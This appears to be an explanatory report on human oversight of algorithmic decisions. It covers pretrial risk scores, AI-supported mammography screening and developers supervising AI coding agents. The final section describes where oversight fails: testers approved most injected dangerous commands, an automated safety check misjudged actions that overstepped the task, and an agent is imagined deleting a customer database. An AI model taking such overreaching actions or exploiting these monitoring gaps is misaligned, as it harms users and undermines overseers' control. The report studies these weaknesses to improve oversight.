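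A second study that year tested different ways of presenting a model's estimates about defendants and loan applicants. Explaining the predictions did not help people use them, but asking people to commit to their own estimate before they saw the model's did. This supports the practice in Allegheny County, where screeners make a recommendation before they run the tool.

But policymakers usually want more than an accurate prediction. In an experiment published in 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make simulated government decisions about releasing defendants or granting home improvement loans. Seeing a risk score drew people's attention to risk and led them to weigh it more heavily against other aims, though no one had told them to. In the pretrial cases, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, people became more cautious, which reduced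 government aid by 8.3 per cent. An overseer who looked only for wrong predictions would not have noticed the change.

The participants in all three experiments were members of the public who read a few lines of text. The experiments are weak evidence about courts, because a judge has experience, hears from lawyers and faces the consequences of the decision.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether risk scores affect a judge's decisions in real cases. From 2017, the county scored arrested people with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new offence. Whether the case number was odd or even determined if the judge saw the scores and the accompanying recommendation. The judge mainly chose between releasing the person on a signed promise to return and demanding cash bail. Kosuke Imai and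 colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and reported in 2023 that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others then asked in a 2025 paper whether judges made better decisions with the score. As in child protection, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other decision, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released. If judges without the score release 600 of these people and judges with the score release 590, then judges with the score must have demanded bail unnecessarily from ten more. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail demands in either half.

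They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They also estimated that following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. The recommendations called for cash bail too often, particularly for people who were not white.

This result fits only half of Green's argument. The county gained little from the tool, as he would expect, and a court that required proof of benefit beforehand might never have adopted it. But the judge's discretion protected defendants from a recommendation that was too strict. The trial covered one county and one fairly simple tool, so other judges may do worse. The trial and the Pittsburgh case, in which screeners resisted many faulty scores, together suggest that experienced people with their own information about a case can oversee a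 tool that members of the public cannot.

### The "MABA-MABA trap" and nine jobs for one person

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say that policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. The name comes from the Fitts list of what people and machines each do best. Policymakers reason, plausibly, that combining inflexible algorithms with flexible people should produce the strengths of both, but the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, or new ones such as automation bias. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but they agree that a combined system needs its own rules.

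They also think that lawmakers seldom say what the person is for, and they distinguish nine kinds of role.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adjust for unusual situations |
| Resilience | Keep the system safe, or stop it, when something fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Ensure that a person considers the case of the individual affected |
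| Accountability | Bear liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human |
| Interface | Help others to use the system |

One person cannot always do several of these jobs at once. Suppose the bank tells its loan officer both to correct the software's errors and to treat refused applicants with dignity. To correct errors, the officer should spend the day on the files where the software is most likely to be wrong, including risky loans it recommended approving. To treat applicants with dignity, the officer should listen to everyone who asks for a conversation, even when the refusal is plainly correct. Those conversations could fill the day and leave the other files unchecked. A moving story may also persuade the officer to override an accurate refusal. The bank could hire two people or decide which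 job comes first, but a rule that only requires "human oversight" gives it no reason to notice this choice.

Article 14 mostly describes the corrective and resilience roles, in which the overseer looks for anomalies, overrides wrong outputs and can stop the system. A separate provision, Article 86, entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's part in certain decisions about them. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the Act as an example of what lawmakers should avoid. Lawmakers improved the final version in one respect by adding a duty for deployers to give overseers training, authority and support.

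### Approving the tool before approving the overseer

Green would move the main safeguard to the stage before an agency starts using an algorithm. Under what he calls institutional oversight, the agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. He would prohibit some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the decision can be mostly automated, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

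The agency would also have to show that the proposed oversight works, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool. It would keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

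This would have protected Williams far better than a second reviewer, because the police would have had to defend a system with a very high error rate before using it on anyone. But it would also delay useful tools. A county that wanted one would need experiments and a public vote, while the existing human process, which may be worse, would need neither. The trial in Colorado, where children had fewer injuries when social workers saw a risk score, produced the kind of evidence Green asks for, but gathering it took 16 months and involved real families.

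Crootof and colleagues prefer to regulate the combined system, drawing on railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. American nuclear regulators license operators, set minimum staffing for the control room, limit working hours to prevent fatigue and require control rooms designed around what people can perceive and do. Rules for train-control equipment require designers to give the operator active functions to perform, much as Fitts and colleagues had advised for air traffic controllers. Regulation of this kind would cover the loan officer's workload of 200 files a day, which Article 14 cannot regulate. It suits industries with a few hundred expensive sites and regular inspections, but thousands of banks, schools and employers will use high-risk AI, and few regulators could examine each workplace so closely. A limit on workload, though, would be fairly easy to check.

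### Sorting oversight by what the person can change

Lawmakers could also be more precise about the design of the human role. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies designs using a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot work out. It treats the person as an "oracle" that the machine can consult for answers during a calculation. A question to the person counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which results are possible. The option to stop the machine does not count.

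They use a route planner to illustrate three designs:

- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The planner offers one route, and the driver can accept or reject it. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function, which means that its result is fixed by the input, whoever the driver is.
- In endpoint action, there is one real query, at the end. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
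- In involved interaction, there are several real queries. The driver and the planner work out the destination, timing and stops together. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

The practical difference can matter more than the mathematical one. A single list of every possible combination of answers could replace twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey, but it would have more than a million entries (2 to the power of 20), and no driver could use it.

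Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, since the result comes from many small contributions. They consider this trade-off unavoidable and criticize Article 14 and the GDPR for treating human involvement too simply to address it. A regulator could use their scheme to ask a provider which kind of oversight its product allows. Software that lets the loan officer only confirm or halt a refusal would be trivial monitoring, however the provider marketed it.

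The scheme describes what a person could change in principle more than what they can change at work. NaviHealth's physicians could approve or refuse care, which is a real query, but some apparently did not read the file. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a list of ways oversight fails. The fault can lie with the overseer, but also with the machine, the workflow, the interface, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws and workplace demands.

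### The people around the overseer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that even this leaves out the role of other people, because most accounts study one person in front of one system. In her view, professionals develop and maintain their expertise through other people, so their ability to oversee AI depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and those affected by the decisions. A precise-looking score can discourage someone from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Chatbots may make this worse. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

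Her account is theoretical, and she does not test whether better relationships prevent harm. But it fits some of the child protection evidence. The Colorado social workers discussed each report as a team, so one member could notice what the others had missed. In Pittsburgh, screeners seldom learned how the tool calculated its scores, and regular conversations with the developers might have exposed the wrong zeros sooner. A bank could adopt the idea cheaply by having loan officers review a few difficult overrides each week with someone from the software company. It would be hard to write into law because an inspector can confirm that a meeting took place but not that anyone felt free to disagree.

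### The value of someone who can stop the system

Green's critics can accept most of his evidence and still want a named overseer. Chiodo and colleagues, citing Crootof and colleagues, call the power to stop a system "a crucial safety role", even when the person can do nothing else. Subtle errors in single cases are hard to detect, but some failures are obvious. A loan officer may not notice that one applicant's score is ten points too low, but will probably notice if the software refuses everyone in a town. If nobody there had the authority to stop the software, the refusals would continue until someone found a manager.

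Imperfect detection can also be worth having when the errors are serious. The officer with the improved software corrected 10 mistakes and wrongly changed 49 good decisions. That is worthwhile only if an uncorrected mistake does more than about five times as much harm as a needless intervention, which may well be true of face matches. When a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct match, the police have to look for other evidence, which they should be doing anyway, whereas accepting a false match may put an innocent person in a cell overnight.

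A named overseer also gives the people affected someone to contact, and that person need not take the blame when something goes wrong. Article 26 is compatible with a sensible division of responsibility, in which the overseer has the power to stop the system and the deployer is responsible for whether the overseer had the training, time and support to use that power.

This defence does not answer Green's complaint that oversight can be used to justify a tool nobody should have bought, so it works best alongside some form of prior approval. It is also weaker where stopping the system harms the person oversight is meant to protect. Stopping the face search would have spared Williams his arrest, but stopping the bank's software leaves an applicant without a loan. She needs an overseer who can read her file and approve the loan.

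## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Green wants agencies to show that a person and an algorithm work well together before relying on the combination. Researchers in southern Sweden did this for breast cancer screening in Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. They used software to choose which X-rays a second radiologist should read, rather than asking radiologists to approve or reject the software's assessments. They tested this division of work as a whole.

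### Two radiologists for every mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have one every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each examination, as European guidelines recommend. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists review it and decide together.

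Programmes differ in whether the two radiologists work independently. In Germany they do, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, the Swedish region that hosted the trial, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion, which makes it more likely that both will make the same mistake, as it does with two reviewers of a face match.

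Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that having a second radiologist read each mammogram finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Finding one more cancer therefore takes about 2,300 second readings, or some 45 hours at the 50 examinations an hour they assume. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses some tumours, which doctors then diagnose before the woman's next screening. Researchers who re-examined the earlier mammograms have found highly suspicious signs in 20 to 30 per cent of these "interval cancers".

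### How the trial divided the work

MASAI used Transpara, a commercial system developed with more than 200,000 examinations. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how the radiologists worked. The last two columns show the results for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Suspicious areas marked | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
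| 1 to 7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10, below the top 1% | Two | Yes | 2,385 | 72 |
| Top 1% | Two | Yes | 490 | 136 |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they could see the marks only after looking at the images themselves. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1 per cent unless the software's finding was obviously false. If the software produced no score, the examination went through standard double reading.

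The hospital's image archive assigned each examination to a group at random after the radiographer had taken the images. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the group. The radiologists had to know it to use the scores, so each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5.

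### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
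| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always good, because treatment harms women whose tumours would never have harmed them. But most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the extra ductal in situ tumours were of the lowest grade.

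The result for interval cancers was less clear. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure, and the result was narrowly within that limit. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel supports a role for AI in screening but correctly notes that the fall was not statistically significant.

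Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. The surplus of 65 must therefore consist of cancers that would have appeared more than two years later, cancers that would never have appeared, and some chance variation. Early detection should reduce the number of cancers at the next round of screening, so later rounds can help separate these explanations. The trial's sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but finding harmless tumours would also raise it.

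### Why this differs from approving a verdict

American, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Under this guidance, the software answers first, and the clinician has to notice when it is wrong. In MASAI, the software mainly changed how much attention each examination received, and at least one radiologist still read every examination and decided whether to recall the woman.

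Somebody had to choose the score at which a second radiologist would also read the examination. The early results suggest that giving examinations scoring 8 or 9 a second reading as well would have added 6,351 readings, about 14 per cent of the AI group's total. Leaving those scoring 1 to 7 to the software alone would have removed two-thirds of the readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. A radiologist has to read about 5,000 of these low-scoring examinations, which takes some 100 hours, to find one cancer. Health services may reasonably disagree about whether this is a good use of the time. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every case partly because the law already covers a radiologist's decision, while the legal position of software that clears women by itself is uncertain.

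Lång and colleagues designed the trial to take advantage of automation bias, whereas the AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of it. They expected a radiologist who saw a score of 2 to raise fewer false alarms, and one who saw a 10 to overlook fewer cancers. The danger was that radiologists would recall everyone with a high score, but despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the top 1 per cent. Recalling all 655 of them would have added about 400 recalls, an increase of over a third. Some of the women who weren't recalled may have had cancer, but Hernström and colleagues reasonably take the low false-alarm rate as evidence that the radiologists' final say mattered.

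The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reading. Other arrangements have had different results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the radiologists did not see the AI's results and a high AI score sent an examination to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had selected it. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased detection by 4 per cent, and using AI alone reduced it by 2 per cent, though both differences could be due to chance. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, AI support increased detection by 13.8 per cent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculates an average across the three studies but advises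 against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

A hospital therefore can't expect MASAI's results just from buying the same software. The trial was run at one centre, where nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Results from routine use are encouraging, though. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations in Denmark's programme, and was 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it in a German study of 463,094 women. These comparisons were not randomised, so differences between the women or the clinics may explain part of the gain.

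### A worked example of complementarity

MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI. It had no group in which AI worked alone, so it did not test for complementarity, which requires the person and the machine together to do better than either alone. For example, if a person and a machine each judged the same 1,000 cases, and the person was right in 800 and the machine in 900, the pair would have to be right in more than 900.

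| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 760 | 40 |
| Person wrong | 140 | 60 |

When the radiologist and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. They disagree in 180 cases, and the radiologist must then choose between their own answer and the AI's without knowing which is right. Overriding the AI would correct a mistake in 40 of these cases and create one in the other 140.

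If the person overrides the machine in half of the 40 cases and a tenth of the 140, they correct 20 mistakes and create 14. The pair then gets 906 of the 1,000 cases right, more than either would alone. If the person instead overrides in a fifth of the 140, they create 28 mistakes, and the pair gets 892 right. That is still much better than the person alone, but the 14 extra unnecessary overrides make the pair worse than the machine alone.

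To derive the general condition, let *M* be the number of cases the machine gets right. Let *G* be the number in which only the person is right, and *B* the number in which only the machine is right. The person overrides in a share *g* of the first kind of disagreement and a share *b* of the second. The pair then gets this many cases right:

*M* + *gG* − *bB*

The pair beats the machine if *gG* > *bB*, meaning that good overrides outnumber bad ones. If *b* and *G* are above zero, this is equivalent to *g*/*b* > *B*/*G*. In the example, *B*/*G* is 140/40, so the person must be more than 3.5 times as likely to override the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. The ratio *g*/*b* is 5 for the first set of overrides and 2.5 for the second. If the machine is more accurate than the person, a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

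Better software makes the condition harder to meet, as it did for the bank's loan officer. If an upgrade fixed 30 of the 40 mistakes the person could have corrected and changed nothing else, the required ratio would rise from 3.5 to 14.

### How often pairs succeed

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Few of the experiments divided the work in advance, as MASAI did, and all used AI that is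 now several generations old.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general form of the condition above and compare it with data from seven medical studies. In each study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
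|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation in small-bowel videos | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions in video clips | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Doctors and the AI together did better than either did alone in the last three tasks, the only three in which the doctors were more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and her colleagues had found the same pattern, but seven studies chosen by one research team can't show how common it is.

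In the knee study, the radiologists made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. They kept their own answer 91 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 84 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. The first percentage, which comes from Campagner and colleagues' own counts, does not fit their suggestion that a strong AI can create a "dominance trap", in which doctors rely on it too much and stop correcting it. In the other three unsuccessful tasks, too, doctors usually kept their correct answers and lost most by keeping wrong ones. Warning the doctors in these tasks about automation bias could therefore have made their results worse.

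### A machine that stops working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether doctors notice when an AI system breaks down. The 48 participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were told that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also did not match the sound.

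The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every correct classification in the last block required overriding the AI, so participants did reject many of its wrong answers. But after the first block, their accuracy with the AI was lower than accuracy without it, which stayed about the same throughout. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

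Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it resembles the first look without marks in MASAI and the screener's initial recommendation in Allegheny County. It did not help in this trial. In the last block, this group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance could explain this gap, so the trial is weak evidence that committing first does harm. But it shows that people can form a correct judgement and then abandon it. The participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so many may have concluded that the mistakes were their own.

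No real system is likely to decline from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about a patient than one recording can tell them. Still, the trial shows a weakness in MASAI's arrangement. If a fault gave low scores to women with cancer, only one radiologist would read their mammograms, without the marks and with a reassuringly low score, so several checks would fail together, as they did in the Zurich control centre.

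A hospital can notice such a fault more easily than an individual radiologist. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring, because they can see patterns across many patients. In the first part of MASAI, for example, about 7 per cent of examinations scored 10. A sudden fall to 3 per cent would be a warning before anyone knew which women had cancer.

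### Skills after months with AI

A doctor's ability to correct an AI system may also fade as the doctor uses it. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. But in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

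Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points within months is worrying. The fall fits Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose skills when automation does the work. But the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the difference. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to spot growths or were just less attentive without the AI's prompts.

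The MASAI trial offers a partial comparison, because the same 16 radiologists read both sets of images over 20 months. Without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same rate as the programme had before the trial, so there is no sign that their unaided reading got worse. Random assignment may have protected their skills by giving them regular practice without AI. A hospital that used AI for every examination would remove that practice unless it kept some unassisted sessions for training, which would require more readings.

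### What jurors think of an ignored flag

If a radiologist dismisses something the AI has marked and the patient turns out to have cancer, a court can see the mark. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the radiologist had used no AI, 56 per cent found against the radiologist. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 73 per cent did. When the AI had missed it too, 50 per cent did, which was not reliably different from the result without AI. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer.

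Research on other doctors suggests the same. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But they showed no similar leniency to doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment and gave standard care instead. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. People in the driving experiments similarly blamed whoever took over from the machine.

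A radiologist who knows this has a reason to recall a woman against their own judgement. A needless recall causes her anxiety and perhaps a biopsy, but it rarely leads to a lawsuit. In the worked example, if fear of liability halved both helpful and harmful overrides, the person would correct 10 mistakes and create 7, and the pair would get 903 cases right instead of 906. If the person stopped overriding altogether, the pair would get 900 right, the same as the machine alone, though a doctor would still sign each result. Fear of liability could help doctors who override too often, as the knee radiologists did, but it discourages overriding whether or not the machine's flag is correct.

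Some evidence suggests that what goes on the record affects how radiologists use AI results. In the 2023 experiment *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a small group of radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, some with wrong AI results. They were less likely to follow the wrong results when they believed the hospital would delete the AI results from the patient's file. The experiment took place at one site, and nobody faced a real lawsuit, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller. Deleting the results would deprive an injured patient of evidence and make it harder for the hospital to discover that its software was failing.

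Jurors can instead be told how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people who learned this were less inclined to blame the radiologist. The finding is relevant to MASAI, where even among the women in the top 1 per cent whom radiologists recalled in the first part of the trial, more than a quarter did not have cancer. Sweden compensates most injured patients through a no-fault insurance scheme, so its radiologists could dismiss a flag with less fear of a jury than their American colleagues. They could also take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists would decide together and neither would have to defend the decision alone.

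## Programmers approving the work of AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents often accept code that no person has read in full, whereas in the MASAI trial at least one radiologist looked at every mammogram. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defines a coding agent as a tool that can read and change a body of code on its own over several steps, by planning, editing files and running commands. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 per cent of developers in a large 2025 survey said they used agents, as did 59 per cent in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

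Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to take 10 per cent off orders over €50. The agent reads the checkout code and proposes a plan, which the developer can correct. It then edits files and runs commands, sometimes stopping to ask for permission. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, a set of edits that other developers can read and comment on. Somebody then merges it, making the edits part of the shop's software.

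People can therefore step in when they set the task, grant permissions, review the changes and merge them. They can catch different mistakes at each point. If the agent also discounts orders of exactly €50, a reviewer can see that in the code. If it deletes a customer database while testing, the finished code won't show it, and only a permission request would have given the developer a chance to prevent it.

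In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not know of any. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but a survey can't establish that this is the reason.

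### What happens to permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests but reject 39 per cent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who approve nearly every request may not be careless, because most commands are harmless. To test whether users read the requests, researchers have to include a command that users should refuse.

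Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers. It also had an automated check, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action, review the commands. The full breakdown can be calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
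| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. If either could block a command, together they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. This is complementarity of a sort, but the testers would have had to answer every request to add those six. They also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

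Anthropic sells the tool. Its testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at the shop. The check is also less reliable in subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone further than employees wanted. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The check has to infer what a developer meant by "clean up the PR", which the developer already knows. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

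An experiment by Yan, described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives some independent support for the finding about people. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than either individual approval or automated review.

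Experienced users are more likely than new ones to skip step-by-step approval, though most of their sessions still include some. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the figures do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

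In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. Claude Code now reads files and edits those inside the project without asking, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits later using version control, software that records every change. Riskier actions go to the check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves many actions from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to roughly level 7, where it acts and then tells the person.

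*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on the plan to reduce the work needed later. In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. A plan is short, and reading it could reveal the misunderstanding about orders of exactly €50. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes some developers who treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. An agent can depart from a good plan, so approving the plan does not replace checking the result.

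### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
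|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Human reviewers did more work, but output grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by the end. At the rates in the table, the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

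He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before and did not reverse a larger share of them. These are weak measures, because a lenient reviewer merges more and some defects take years to surface. The doubling also overstates what AI contributed. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI, at a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. This estimate is also uncertain, because they could not assign the tools at random.

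Reviewers approved the code at a pace set by the chief technology officer, whose target rewarded merging but not reviewing. This helps explain why approvals without comment roughly doubled for the typical reviewer while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Automated review does not remove the problem, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), whose interviews suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

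### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day under one supervising engineer.

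In a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, the software company SmartBear advised reviewers to read no more than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, each day's translation would take 97 hours to read, and the whole original about 27 working weeks. The Rust version added more than a million lines, so reading all of it would take one person roughly a year. Each day's translation was also as long as about 800 typical pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, where the median was 61 lines.

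Sumner did not try to read all the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For every agent writing code, at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasons for them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the program compile and pass its tests.

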